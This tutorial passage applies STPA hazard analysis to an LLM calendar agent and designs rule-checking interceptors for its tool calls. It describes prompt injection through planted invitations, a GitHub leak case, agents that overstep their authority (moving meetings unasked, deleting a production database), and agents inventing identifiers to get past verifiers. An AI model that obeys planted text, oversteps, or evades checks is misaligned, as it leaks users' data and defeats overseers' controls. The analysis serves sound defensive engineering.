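|---|---|---|---|
| Operator to agent | Chooses the model, writes its standing instructions, grants permissions | Logs and complaints | Leaks that nobody notices |
| User to agent | Edits the calendar, accepts or refuses a proposal | A question, such as whether to move the meeting to 3 o'clock | The text of the email that will follow |
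| Agent to calendar | Changes an event with `update_event` | The events that `list_events` returns | Who wrote each piece of text |
| Agent to mail service | Sends a message with `send_email` | Confirmation that the service accepted the message | Replies and objections |

The agent does not control colleagues or strangers, but their invitations add text to the calendar that the agent will later read.

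The agent needs one box for the model, which picks a tool and writes the details of the call, and another for the ordinary program that makes the call. A rule in that program can hold even when the model misbehaves, so analysts who draw a single box for both miss a good place for defences.

In the diagram, the user controls the agent and the agent controls the calendar. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a dual role. Both loops therefore need checking, the first for whether the user can steer the agent and the second for whether the agent steers the calendar and mailbox correctly.

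Drawing the links reveals two weaknesses even before we consider attacks. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the agent may negotiate over email, but none of its three tools reads mail. If Bob replies by email that 3 o'clock is impossible, the agent has no obvious way to find out. He might decline through the calendar instead, and `list_events` might show that he did, but the designers would have to make sure of it.

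The other weakness is in the user's approval. In the paper's example, the user says "Yes, sure" when asked about moving the meeting with Bob. The question doesn't mention an email, let alone show its text, so the user controls only the move, although the email causes the harm.

A control diagram doesn't show stored copies of the private data, so the analysts should also list each copy and who can read it. After a leak by email, the copies include those in the user's sent folder, Bob's inbox and the logs.

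### Step 3: unsafe control actions

*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) illustrates how to word an unsafe control action with the example of a car whose computer provides the shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving. The statement includes the controller, the type of error, the command and the context, and a label links it to a hazard. The context is essential because shifting into park is harmless in a stationary car. Unsafe control actions involving email need context too, because telling Bob the details of a meeting he attends is the agent's job.

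The table applies the four types to the two commands that change something. All of its entries are new, although U1 builds on the paper's remark about high-priority meetings.

| Type | `send_email` | `update_event` |
|---|---|---|
| Given | E1: The agent emails details of a private event to someone who is not attending it [H-1]. E2: The agent emails people whom the change does not concern [H-4]. | U1: The agent moves a meeting that has to stay at its time [H-3]. U2: The agent writes a private reason for a move into the description of a shared meeting [H-1]. |
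| Not given | E3: The agent moves a meeting and does not email an attendee [H-2]. | U3: The agent emails a new time and does not move the meeting [H-2]. |
| Mistimed | E4: The agent emails a new time before the user has agreed to it [H-2]. | U4: The agent moves a meeting on the basis of an old list, after a colleague has already changed it [H-3]. |
| Wrong duration | E5: The agent stops after emailing some of the attendees [H-2]. E6: The agent keeps emailing proposals after the attendees have settled on a time [H-4]. | U5: The agent stops partway through a chain of moves and leaves two events at the same time [H-3]. U6: The agent goes on moving events after it has resolved the conflict [H-3]. |

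The duration type needs some interpretation. Barrett and colleagues reserve it for continuous commands, such as holding a brake, and sending a single email is not continuous. But an agent often makes a series of calls, which can end too early or go on too long. If the analysts treat the whole round of notices as one command, they can use this type to find E5 and E6, which they might otherwise miss. Where a type yields nothing, they can leave the cell empty, as Berger does in her own example.

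U2 exposes a mistake in step 1. If attendees can read the description of a shared meeting, the agent can reveal the medical appointment to Bob without sending any email. H-1 mentions only outgoing email, so the label on U2 doesn't fit. Berger expects teams to find such mistakes and advises them either to go back and amend the list or to make a note where they found the problem. Here it is worth amending H-1 to "text that other people can read contains private details they have no right to see", which also covers the logs. A filter on `send_email` alone would not have prevented the same leak through the calendar.

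Like the hazards, the entries leave out causes, so E1 is worded the same whether the cause is a model error, a stranger's invitation or a faulty address book.

The user and the operator also give commands, and a full analysis would include those commands. For example, the user might accept a proposal without knowing that the agent will explain the change to Bob, or the operator might let the agent edit every calendar in the office when it needs only one.

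### Step 4: accidental and deliberate causes

For each unsafe control action, the analysts look for possible causes in each part of the control loop. Barrett and colleagues provide prompts for each part, but they wrote them for a person controlling a process with an AI in it. The prompts don't cover AI controllers or malicious people, so we have to adapt them for an agent that controls a calendar.

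| Part of the loop | Prompt from Barrett and colleagues | Question for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Is the rule for choosing commands flawed, badly implemented or out of date? | Do the standing instructions limit what an email may contain, and does the model follow them? |
| Picture of the world | Does the controller misunderstand the process, its response to commands, or the accuracy of the feedback? | Does the agent have the right idea of who attends which event and which events are private? |
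| Tools | Is the command wrong, missing or late, or is there a problem with authentication? | Does `send_email` deliver the intended text to the intended people, and who else can use it? |
| Feedback | Is the feedback wrong, missing or late? | Who wrote the text that `list_events` returns, and what is absent from it? |
| Controlled process | Does the process behave differently from what its designer intended, or change over time? | Do the calendar and mail service do what the agent asks, and does the agent do what the user asks? |

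When the controller is a language model, analysts also need to ask whether feedback can change its rules for acting, as well as its information about the world. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The computer received a touchdown signal while the craft was still in the air, so it disabled the thruster and the lander crashed. The false signal changed the computer's information about whether the craft had landed, but it could not change the rule about when to disable the thruster.

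A language model has no such separation, because its instructions and its tools' results usually arrive in the same stream of text. Doshi and colleagues note that one tool's output can then influence all the reasoning that follows. So the analysts should ask whether the text in each feedback link could mislead the agent, and whether it could give the agent an order.

The next table lists causes of E1, in which the agent emails details of a private event to someone not attending it.

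| Part of the loop | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | The standing instructions ask for a reason with every change and don't say which reasons to leave out | A stranger's invitation tells the agent to explain every change in full |
| Picture of the world | The agent does not recognise from the title that the appointment is private | Someone adds colleagues to the appointment's guest list, so the agent treats them as attendees |
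| Tools | The mail tool expands "Bob's team" into a list for the whole department | An intruder alters the mail tool so that it copies every message to an outside address |
| Feedback | `list_events` returns full details of every event, including those the agent doesn't need | Someone removes the mark that identifies the appointment as private |

Doshi and colleagues cite a real case with the same structure as the stranger's invitation. On the software-hosting site GitHub, planted instructions led an agent to read files in a private repository and then publish their contents publicly. Each action was an ordinary use of the agent's tools, and the leak came from doing one after the other.

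The entries in the "Tools" row show the limits of a ready-made checklist. Berger's appendix, adapted from the *STPA Handbook*, marks only two entries as security matters, one in which an adversary introduces a flaw into the control algorithm and one in which an adversary affects the feedback. The half of the checklist covering the command path and the controlled process has no entry for adversaries, so an analyst who relied on it could easily miss the altered mail tool. It helps to reread each accidental entry and ask how someone could cause the same thing on purpose.

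Each table cell is a note that the analysts still have to expand into a causal scenario. In one possible accidental scenario for E1, the user enters a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and `list_events` returns its title with everything else. The standing instructions require a reason with every change, so the model gives the appointment as the reason, and `send_email` delivers it to Bob. In a deliberate scenario, the standing instructions call for short notices, but the model instead follows a stranger's calendar invitation that calls for full explanations.

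Both scenarios begin with `list_events` returning more than the agent needs and end with `send_email` accepting any text. A change at either point would help against both, whereas better standing instructions might prevent only the accident.

Thomas recommends building scenarios from the top down, starting with the unsafe command, instead of searching backwards for a first event. Barrett and colleagues add that a cause and a hazard can occur at the same moment, so a chain of events in time may mislead. The overlong list of calendar events is an example, because it is present every time the agent runs and doesn't set off a sequence of events.

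The causes of U1, in which the agent moves a meeting that has to stay at its time, look rather different.

| Part of the loop | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Nobody has written down which meetings outrank others, so the model guesses | The text of an invitation claims priority over everything else that day |
| Picture of the world | The title "Catch-up with Dana" does not show that Dana is the firm's largest client | A rival sends an invitation for the same hour, which creates a clash |
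| Tools | `update_event` moves a whole weekly series instead of one meeting | Someone with a stolen password moves the meeting, and the log attributes the change to the agent |
| Feedback | The user's refusal reaches the agent after it has made the change | An intruder suppresses the notice of the change, so nobody corrects it in time |

The rival's invitation is an ordinary event at an inconvenient hour, and the agent reacts to it as its designers intended. A detector for planted instructions would miss the invitation because it contains none. To stop this attack, the designers would have to limit whose invitations can displace an existing meeting. The same limit would help when a well-meaning colleague sends an invitation for the wrong hour.

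The stolen password is an odd entry because the agent gives no command. Berger's checklist includes this case, where the actuator responds as if the controller had sent something, among the ways a command can go wrong after it leaves the controller. Strictly, the entry explains H-3, not U1. The analysts should correct the label but keep the entry, since a stolen password leads to the same loss and calls for a different defence.

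The prompts from Barrett and colleagues apply almost as written to the upper loop, where a person controls the agent. Several concern people who could act but don't. In one scenario, controllers relax their safeguards after a quiet period because they assume that no accidents means no danger. The calendar's user might similarly stop reading proposals after a few uneventful weeks. In another scenario, an organisation depends on an AI too heavily to switch it off, which could happen to an office that has lost the habit of arranging its own meetings. Speed is also a problem, because the agent can send an email before the user has finished reading the question on the screen.

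Barrett and colleagues also ask what the human controller gets wrong about the AI, such as its abilities, its goals or the effects of an update. After a change of model, the operator may assume that the agent still asks before each move because the old one did. Some of their prompts cover an AI that behaves well only when it can predict that someone will check. This seems unlikely in a calendar agent, but the program around the agent should still write the log, because the agent could omit something by mistake as easily as by design.

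### Overstepping: no attacker and no broken part

One kind of cause, an agent acting without authority, fits neither column. Suppose the user agrees to move Bob's meeting to 3 o'clock, when there is already a call with a supplier. To make room, the agent moves the call without asking. Nobody has attacked the system, the tools work, and the agent's information about the calendar is accurate. The software gives the agent permission to edit any event, but the agent lacks the authority to move the call because the user agreed only to move Bob's meeting.

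Barrett and colleagues come closest to this in their prompts for the controlled process, which include an AI that ranks its goals differently than its designers intended. They illustrate it with a hypothetical agent that monitors chats for bomb threats. Its developers trained it to value privacy highly, so it fails to flag conversations when a flag would identify the people involved. Cisco cites a similar real event, in which a coding agent deleted a production database during a freeze on changes.

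A two-column table handles such cases badly because of the agent's dual role. The agent improperly carried out a safe command from the user ("move Bob's meeting") by giving the calendar an unsafe one. Analysts can miss this if they look only at the lower loop, where the software allowed the tool call, or only at the upper loop, where the user's request was reasonable.

An analyst could reasonably object that overstepping belongs among the accidental causes, as a flaw in the agent's decision-making, because STPA was designed for losses in which no part breaks. The method allows that choice. Berger describes an extension of STPA for joint analysis that works this way, classifying every causal factor as accidental or intentional. The extension also adds a type of unsafe control action for commands that the receiver does not follow, which would cover an agent that ignores a user's refusal.

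A separate column helps the team choose the right remedy. If the cause is listed under "accidental", the team is likely to try to make the agent more accurate, with better data or a more capable model. Neither would help here, since the agent already knew about the supplier's call. A more capable model might even overstep more often, because it would find more ways to finish the task. The remedy is to limit what the agent may do without asking, and somebody has to decide where that limit lies.

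To decide whether an entry belongs in the third column, the analysts can imagine that every tool works, no event title is deceptive and the agent's understanding of the calendar is correct. If the agent could still give the command to finish its task, the entry counts as overstepping and belongs there. Without this test, the team would soon be using the column for everything it cannot explain.

The third column also needs different contents. The other two columns record which part of the loop went wrong, but when the agent oversteps, no single part has failed. One entry for each unsafe control action is enough, provided it records the task, the limit and what let the agent exceed it.

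| Unsafe control action | Task the agent was finishing | Limit it crossed | Who set the limit | What made this possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: private details go to someone who is not attending | Getting Bob to accept the new time after the user called the meeting hard to move | The reason for a change stays private | The operator, in the standing instructions | `send_email` accepts any text |
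| U1: a meeting moves that has to stay | Clearing 3 o'clock for Bob's meeting | The user approves each move | Nobody; the user took it for granted | `update_event` works on every event |

The column on who set the limit is probably the most useful. In the E1 entry, the agent exceeded a limit that had been set, so the operator needs something stronger than an instruction. In the U1 entry, nobody had stated the limit, so it would be unfair to say the agent disobeyed. Someone first has to ask users which moves they want to approve, and users may disagree.

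The analysts record the task the agent was given and the actions it took, both of which should be in the log. They don't need to settle whether the agent has goals of its own. After a real incident they may still be unable to tell overstepping from a misreading, because the log will not show whether the model took "Yes, sure" to cover the supplier's call. If so, they should enter both causes and look for a limit that works for either.

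An attacker can also exploit overstepping. A rival who knows that the agent clears space for urgent meetings can send an urgent invitation to make it move other meetings. The entry for this attack belongs in the deliberate column, with a reference to the overstepping entry, because a limit on unapproved moves would also stop the rival.

### Common mistakes

A published list of attacks is more useful at the end of step 4, when the analysts can check whether each technique has a place in their tables, than at the start. Some teams begin with the list and ask which attacks apply to their agent. For the calendar agent, they would soon find planted instructions, which fill one of the eight cells in the table for E1, but they would probably not think of an agent that stops after emailing half the attendees. They could also miss the rival's invitation, because nothing in it looks like an attack.

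Diagrams of agents often show the model and its tools but leave out the people. Without the user in the diagram, the analysts would not have noticed that by saying "Yes, sure" the user approved a move but not an email. Berger recommends asking how a person chose a command, what they believed about the system, and how they came to believe it. The calendar's user chose by reading a one-line question, and believed that only the time would change because the question covered nothing else. Asking for approval more often may not solve the problem, since Doshi and colleagues warn that people stop paying attention to requests when they get too many.

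Testing only the model can also miss most of a system's unsafe control actions. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) lists 17 for a system that answers questions about long military planning orders. Four are the language model's, such as giving a false or late answer. Seven belong to the components that search for relevant passages, and the other six involve the interface, the system as a whole, or a person who fails to check its output.

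*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) takes the same approach further. It applies STPA to an AI tool that helps engineers carry out hazard analyses, and treats the model, the checks on its output, the gate that releases reports and the on-call engineer all as controllers. The hazards it finds include both an accident, in which a report is emailed with unresolved errors, and an attack, in which a tampered description steers the analysis. The release gate that should stop the accident is separate from the model.

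Finally, an analysis can go out of date because it assumes a fixed set of tools. Doshi and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes it easy to add tools that interact in ways nobody foresaw, and mention that some people expect agents to find new tools themselves. With three tools, there are 3 × 2 = 6 ways for the output of one to influence a call to another. Adding a fourth doubles that to 4 × 3 = 12.

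Suppose the operator adds a tool that reads mail, so the agent can learn that Bob has refused 3 o'clock. This closes the feedback gap from step 2, but it also lets anyone who knows the user's address get text into the model's input without needing an invitation. The analysts can prepare for such a change by listing the assumed tools in the scope of the analysis and treating "the operator adds a tool" as a command in the control structure. That command then gets its own row in step 3, where one entry might be "the operator adds a tool that reads outside text while the agent can send email without approval".

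## Turning findings into enforceable requirements and settling conflicts

The constraint against private details in outgoing email is still too vague for software to enforce. To make it precise, developers first write a requirement, which describes in ordinary words how the agent should behave. Then they write a specification, in which every term refers to something software can look up or count, such as a guest list or the order of tool calls.

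Doshi and colleagues do this twice for the calendar agent. Their requirements correspond to hazards H-1 and H-2 in the worked example.

| Hazard | Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: Others can read private details | Notification emails contain only the event's time, location, title and description. They contain no private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user authorises it. | Privacy rule: Event details are private to everyone who is not attending, and anything derived from them is at least as private. Each `send_email` call leaves out data that is private to its recipient. The user may confirm privacy labels. |
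| H-2: The calendar and the attendees have different times | When the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all other attendees. | Notice rule: One `send_email` to every attendee directly follows each `update_event`. |

The privacy rule checks only whether the recipient is on the appointment's guest list. Bob is not on it, so the agent may not tell him anything about the appointment, whether it is for a medical treatment or a haircut. The rule therefore avoids the hard judgement of whether the appointment's title is sensitive, which a second model screening outgoing mail has to make. But it also stops the agent from telling Bob about the haircut when the user wouldn't mind.

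The wording changes slightly in translation. "Promptly" becomes "directly", and "all other attendees" becomes "every attendee", which taken literally includes the user. Since `send_email` takes one address, only one email can come directly after an update, so a programmer has to read the notice rule as covering the next several calls. An empty email would also satisfy the notice rule. Because the privacy rule covers only `send_email`, the agent could still write the reason for a move into the description of a shared meeting (U2 in the worked example). These gaps are easy to fix once someone notices them, but until then the software enforces the rules as written.

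### Labels and information flow control

The privacy rule is an example of information flow control, in which software attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label whenever the data moves. Programmers have long used it, for example, to keep unchecked input out of database queries.

For the calendar agent, the label can be the set of people who may see the data. Call it R. The medical appointment has R = {user}, and the meeting with Bob has R = {user, Bob}. If the agent writes a sentence using both, only people in both sets may read it:

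R(sentence) = {user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}

An email may go out only if its recipient is in R, so this one cannot go to Bob. The label also covers paraphrases. If the model replaces the title with "a health matter", a keyword filter may miss it, but the phrase keeps the appointment's label because it still comes from the appointment. The rule applies whether the model made a mistake or followed a stranger's instruction.

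It is hard to tell which information a sentence draws on. `list_events` returns the whole calendar, and any of it can influence what the model writes afterwards. To be safe, a program would have to treat every later sentence as drawing on every event. The user is usually the only person on every guest list, so the agent could not email anyone else. Doshi and colleagues list remedies including tracking which inputs actually influenced an output and hiding values from the model. For example, the model could see that the user is busy from 12 to 1 but not why.

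Somebody also has to supply the labels, and the Model Context Protocol, through which many agents connect to their tools, has only a few optional annotations. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring each tool to declare at least what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. A program could then block any flow of data marked "private" to a tool marked "external write", and ask the user when a label is "unsure". If `update_event` carried the "external write" mark for shared meetings, this rule would also keep data marked "private" out of their descriptions. However, a plain "private" mark is too coarse for the privacy rule, which depends on who the recipient is.

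The "untrusted" label is the most useful against attackers, but neither specification uses it. Another rule could require the user's approval whenever text from a stranger's invitation might influence an `update_event` call.

### Block, require, allow or confirm

Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four tiers, which apply both to the movement of data and to the order of tool calls.

| Tier | Effect | Example for the calendar agent |
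|---|---|---|
| Block | The program refuses the call | Private data may not flow into `send_email` |
| Require | Another call must happen | Each attendee gets one email after an update |
| Allow | The call goes ahead without a question | The first notice to each attendee after an update |
| Confirm | The user decides | An email would include private information |

The "allow" tier reduces the number of questions, so the user is more likely to read the rest. Doshi and colleagues want a separate program to intercept each tool call and apply the rules before the call runs. Rules written into the model's prompt would work only if the model followed them.

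### The check in Alloy

To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues modelled the extended protocol in Alloy, a language and tool for checking designs. Their model contains execution steps, tools and messages, and each message has labels for confidentiality and integrity. They defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. They also added steps that can make a flow acceptable, such as user confirmation.

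Alloy then searched for runs in which the leak condition was true. It quickly found some without the rules, including one in which private data reached an external email, but none with them. Safe runs were still possible under the rules, such as one in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants. Confirming this was essential, because a rule that refused every tool call would also prevent every leak.

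Alloy checks every possible arrangement, but only up to a chosen number of objects, as Kolb and colleagues explain. If the search covers runs of up to ten steps, it will miss a leak that needs eleven. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct. Doshi and colleagues consider that reasonable for a company's own tools, but say that an open market of tools would need something more, such as certification. They checked a design and had not yet built the program that would intercept calls in a real agent, so the result does not show how often the rules would interrupt a user or whether an attacker could bypass the program.

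### "Safety property" as a technical term

Formal work on agents uses the term "safety property" from formal logic, where it has little to do with harm. A safety property is a condition that some bad event never happens, where "bad" means whatever the writer wants to exclude. If a run violates a safety property, the violation occurs at a definite step. A liveness property is a condition that something good eventually happens.

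The notice rule shows the difference. With G for "at every step", X for "at the next step" and F for "now or at some later step", two versions for a meeting with one other attendee are:

- G(update → X email): the very next call after an update is an email.
- G(update → F email): an email follows an update at some point.

The first is a safety property, because a monitor can report a violation as soon as the next call is something else. The second is a liveness property. A monitor can never report a violation while the agent is still running, because the agent might still send the email. But an attendee who never hears about the new time suffers the same loss under either rule.

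*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) uses "safety" in both senses. It first defines safety as preventing unintended or harmful consequences in the world. It then proposes 30 formal properties for systems in which a host agent divides a request among other agents and tools, and here "safety" is one class of property alongside liveness, completeness and fairness. One safety property requires the host to reply only after it has invoked every subtask, which may not affect anyone's wellbeing. Another requires the host to validate an outside agent before using it, which most engineers would call a security check.

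These properties can also conflict. If an outside agent fails validation, the host is not allowed to invoke it and may be unable to reply to the user, yet a liveness property requires that every request eventually gets a reply. The host must then make a new plan without that agent or break a rule. Allegrini and colleagues leave checks of real code, which would probably expose such conflicts, to future work.

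### Four kinds of interaction

Safety and security measures can affect each other in four ways. Kolb and colleagues take these from an earlier survey of industrial control systems, but the calendar examples are new.

| Interaction | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | Safety depends on security, or the reverse | The privacy rule relies on the guest list, so anyone who can add colleagues to the list can make the rule permit a leak |
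| Reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | If the user has to approve each move, the agent can't overstep and a rival's invitation can't displace a meeting unnoticed |
| Conflict | The two sets of requirements or measures work against each other | Full logs help engineers trace a mistake, but give an intruder another copy of the medical details |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | A check for the right time zone, and encryption of the agent's stored memory |

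The same measure can belong in more than one row. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (Arnaboldi and Aspinall, 2022) analyses the outage that took all of Facebook's services offline for about six hours in October 2021. In its reconstruction, an engineer sent out a faulty update, an automatic check failed to catch it, and a protective procedure then withdrew the company's servers from the internet's address system. A security response had disabled remote access, so engineers had to repair the servers in person. Disabling remote access before the faulty update would have reinforced safety by preventing the update, but afterwards it conflicted with safety. The attack half of the paper's diagram comes from another example, so the case illustrates these interactions but is weaker evidence of how common they are.

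Arnaboldi and Aspinall conclude that conflicts appear almost exclusively in incident response. This seems too narrow for agents, since two rules can also conflict during normal operation.

### Two rules that cannot both hold

Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy of blocking `send_email` once the agent has called `list_events`. That call puts the whole calendar in the model's context, and the block prevents the agent from leaking anything by email. Suppose a security team adopts this block rule and a safety team adopts the notice rule.

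A user adds a medical appointment. The agent calls `list_events`, finds the clash with Bob's meeting, and calls `update_event` to move the meeting to 3 o'clock. Now the notice rule requires an email to Bob and the block rule forbids it. In symbols:

- Block rule: G(list → G ¬email)
- Notice rule: G(update → X email)
- Together they imply: G(list → G ¬update)

The last line means that once the agent has listed the events, it is not allowed to update any of them. Neither team wrote that rule or would want it. An agent could satisfy both teams' rules by moving meetings before looking at the calendar, or by looking at the calendar and doing nothing.

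In practice, the result may be worse than an idle agent. A program that checks one call at a time would allow the calendar update, because the agent has not broken any rule yet, and then refuse the email. The calendar would then show 3 o'clock while Bob expects noon, which is hazard H-2. If the program checked whether the required email would be permitted before allowing the update, it would at least leave the meeting where it was.

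There are several ways out.

| Change | Do private details stay private? | Does Bob hear about the move? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the block and let the user write to Bob | Yes, as far as the agent's email is concerned | If the user remembers | The agent does only half the job |
| Drop the block | Only if the model behaves | Yes | The original leak is possible again |
| Ask the user to approve each email | If the user reads it properly | After the user answers | Delay, and too many questions |
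| Hide unrelated events before the model writes | If the program hides the right ones | Yes | A mistake in the selection exposes everything the model can still see |
| Have the program fill in a fixed template | Yes, apart from what the move itself suggests | Yes | The agent can't explain or negotiate |

A template for routine notices, with user approval for any other email, looks best for this agent. The program would write "The meeting has moved from 12 to 3", taking both times from the `update_event` call. The block rule would then apply only to text written by the model. The template must not include a "reason" field that the model fills in, and it shouldn't copy a meeting title that the agent could edit, because either could leak private details. Limiting `update_event` to changing times would prevent leaks through both the title and the description.

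The update and the notice should also succeed or fail together. If the user has to approve an email, the agent should ask before it moves the meeting, showing the new time and the email's text in the same question. Otherwise Bob's calendar might be wrong until the user answers.

Kolb and colleagues model an older conflict of this kind in Alloy. A building's doors must open so that people can escape a fire, but they must stay closed so that a burglar cannot enter. Enforcing either requirement violates the other, unless the building never catches fire. In Event-B, another formal language, the same example works only if a fire and a burglary are assumed never to happen at the same time. Such an assumption hides the conflict that the modelling revealed.

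The model includes whether a door can be opened, but not from which side. A real emergency exit opens from the inside without a key and stays locked from the outside, so it meets both requirements. The block rule has a similar flaw because it applies to `send_email` regardless of what the email contains. When two rules conflict, it is worth looking for a distinction missing from both before deciding which one should take priority.

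STPA has no step for finding conflicts between rules, so analysts must look for them deliberately. Kolb and colleagues note that STAMP, the theory behind STPA, is not designed to express these interactions, although an analysis may reveal conflicts. Ten rules make 45 pairs to compare, and three rules can be impossible to satisfy together even when every pair is compatible. Analysts can test all the rules at once by asking a tool such as Alloy to find a run that obeys every rule and in which the agent lists the events, moves a meeting and notifies everyone. If the tool finds no such run, either the rules conflict or the search bound is too small.

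### Who may use the stop button

Letting more people stop the agent improves safety but weakens security. A colleague who receives the medical email should be able to stop the agent before it writes to the rest of the office. But if anyone can stop it, so can a rival who wants to keep the user's meetings disorganised.

Stopping an agent and restarting it are separate powers. Any attendee could be allowed to pause a calendar agent, while only the user or the operator could resume it, and the program could record who paused it and limit repeated pauses. A malicious colleague could then cause some inconvenience but could not make the agent do anything. That is acceptable for a calendar agent, because people can arrange their own meetings for an afternoon. But a needless stop could lead to deaths if the agent dispatches ambulances, so there the stop button should hand control to a human dispatcher,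 and fewer people should have it.

The button has to act on the program that runs the tools. If "stop" is only a message to the model, a stranger could send an invitation that imitates it or tells the model to ignore it. The designers also have to decide what happens to unfinished work. If someone presses the button between the update and the notice, Bob will come at the wrong time. The program could send the pending template notice and then stop, which is safe because the model writes none of it.

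Security staff may want a stronger measure, such as cancelling the agent's password. The Facebook case shows why they should first check who needs that access for repairs. An operator who uses the same account to move meetings back needs a separate one.

### When the rule-checker is offline

A program that intercepts and checks every tool call can crash or lose its connection. If calls then go through unchecked, the system "fails open", and an attacker who can disable the program can remove every rule at once. If the system instead blocks every call, it "fails closed", and the same attacker can stop the agent from working. Kolb and colleagues mention a physical version of the problem, in which a burglar sets off the fire alarm to release the lock.

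Whether an agent should fail closed when its checker is unavailable can differ from one call to another. The calendar agent should fail closed for emails written by the model, since a late email usually does less harm than a leak. It should also stop updating events, because each update creates a duty to notify people. Template notices for updates already made can still go out if the program sending them does not depend on the checker.

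While the checker is down, the agent should also stop reading the calendar, or else start again with an empty context when the checker returns. The checker records which private data the model has seen. If the agent keeps calling `list_events` during the outage, that record will be incomplete, and private text could later pass without a label.

Failing closed is the wrong default when blocking a message could cause harm. If its checker is down, an agent that passes on alarms from a patient monitor should probably keep sending them to the ward's usual number, even if this means some loss of privacy. Whether the agent fails open or closed, someone must be told that the checker is down, or the outage could last for weeks.

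### How far such rules reach

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on writing formal rules for agents, checking plans against them and enforcing them. It departs from the usual terminology by calling any temporal-logic formula about a plan a "safety property", which would include both versions of the notice rule.

They identify writing the rules as the bottleneck. On the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better. In a different test, which used temporal logic, a tool that asked people to resolve ambiguities raised accuracy from 44.4% to 86.11%. A wrong rule is still dangerous because the checker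 will report that everything is fine. For an agent with a handful of rules, people can write and review the rules themselves, though the small slips in the notice rule suggest they should also test them on example runs.

The most mature way to enforce a rule is to monitor each call as the agent works. But Dantas and colleagues find that the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and that the verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions. That range covers rescheduling one meeting, but probably not a week of negotiation with a dozen people.

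Blocking unsafe actions may also leave the task undone. The survey describes an experiment on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with explicit policies, using two fairly small open models. The enforcement system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, a gap Dantas and colleagues call the "verifier tax". When a check stopped the agents, they invented user identifiers to get past it. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low, because it rests on one study in one narrow domain, and nobody has replicated the figures.

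A calendar agent could similarly get around a privacy rule. If the program blocks an email to Bob about the appointment, the agent might add Bob to the guest list and try again, and the rule would then allow the email. The agent therefore needs a rule against changing guest lists without approval.

It may also help to offer the agent a permitted alternative instead of only refusing. Agent-C, another system in the survey, steers the model to a compliant tool call when the one it was about to make would break a rule. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The tests covered only retail and airline tasks, but the result suggests that when the program refuses the calendar agent's free-text email, it should offer the template.

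The evidence is thin overall. Dantas and colleagues rate seven of the field's nine main claims at the lowest level of certainty. A later check of their search found ten relevant studies they had missed, so their conclusions may change. None of the approaches they reviewed was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirements and able to keep the agent useful.

Developers can get stronger guarantees by giving the agent less freedom. The AgentProof tool checks fixed workflows before release, in less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of the 18 workflows in its evaluation, 55% failed a policy on human approval. The calendar agent could also follow a fixed workflow in which it lists the events, proposes a move, waits for approval, updates the calendar and sends the template. Such a tool could check every path through this workflow in advance, but the agent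 could no longer negotiate with Bob over email, which was one of the reasons for using an agent.

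## Ranking the scenarios and testing the analysis

Analysing even a small agent produces more scenarios than analysts can deal with at once. The calendar agent has only two commands that change anything, yet the analysis found 12 unsafe control actions, each with several possible causes. Berger writes that STPA can yield hundreds or thousands of entries and has no procedure for ranking them, so they all look equally important. Teams often add a risk score that combines severity with likelihood. A single score works badly in a joint analysis, because accidents happen at some rate, while attackers choose when to act and can try again.

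### What a 99% filter achieves

Suppose a filter reads the calendar agent's outgoing mail and stops 99% of the emails that contain private details. If the agent would otherwise leak private details by mistake 200 times a year, the filter reduces this to 2.

Suppose a stranger sends invitations designed to cause a leak, and the filter stops each attempt with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

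| Independent attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The same formula applies to accidents, so 100 faulty drafts also have a 63% chance of producing at least one leak. But the number of faulty drafts depends on the agent's workload and does not rise when the filter improves. If the filter improves to stop 99.9%, an attacker can send ten times as many invitations and have the same 63% chance as before. Accidental leaks are also random and may reveal only something harmless, such as a haircut, while an attacker aims for the appointment that will do the most harm.

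This affects which defences are worth having. With the 99% filter, a stranger limited to 5 invitations has about a 5% chance of success. With the 99.9% filter and 100 invitations, the chance is about 10%. The limit therefore reduces the risk more than a tenfold improvement in the filter does, at least until the stranger uses several addresses. But the limit does nothing about the agent's own mistakes, so a team that looked only at accident rates would see no reason to adopt it.

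Real attempts are rarely independent. If the filter always reacts to the same text in the same way, sending one invitation 100 times is no better than sending it once. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 63%. But learning requires feedback, and a stranger who plants an invitation does not receive the email to Bob. A malicious colleague on the mailing list would see at once which wording had worked.

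Analysts can record an expected rate for accidents, such as leaks per 1,000 emails, but for attacks it is more useful to record what the attacker needs, including access to the calendar, the number of attempts, and a way to see the result.

### Severity, priority numbers and coverage

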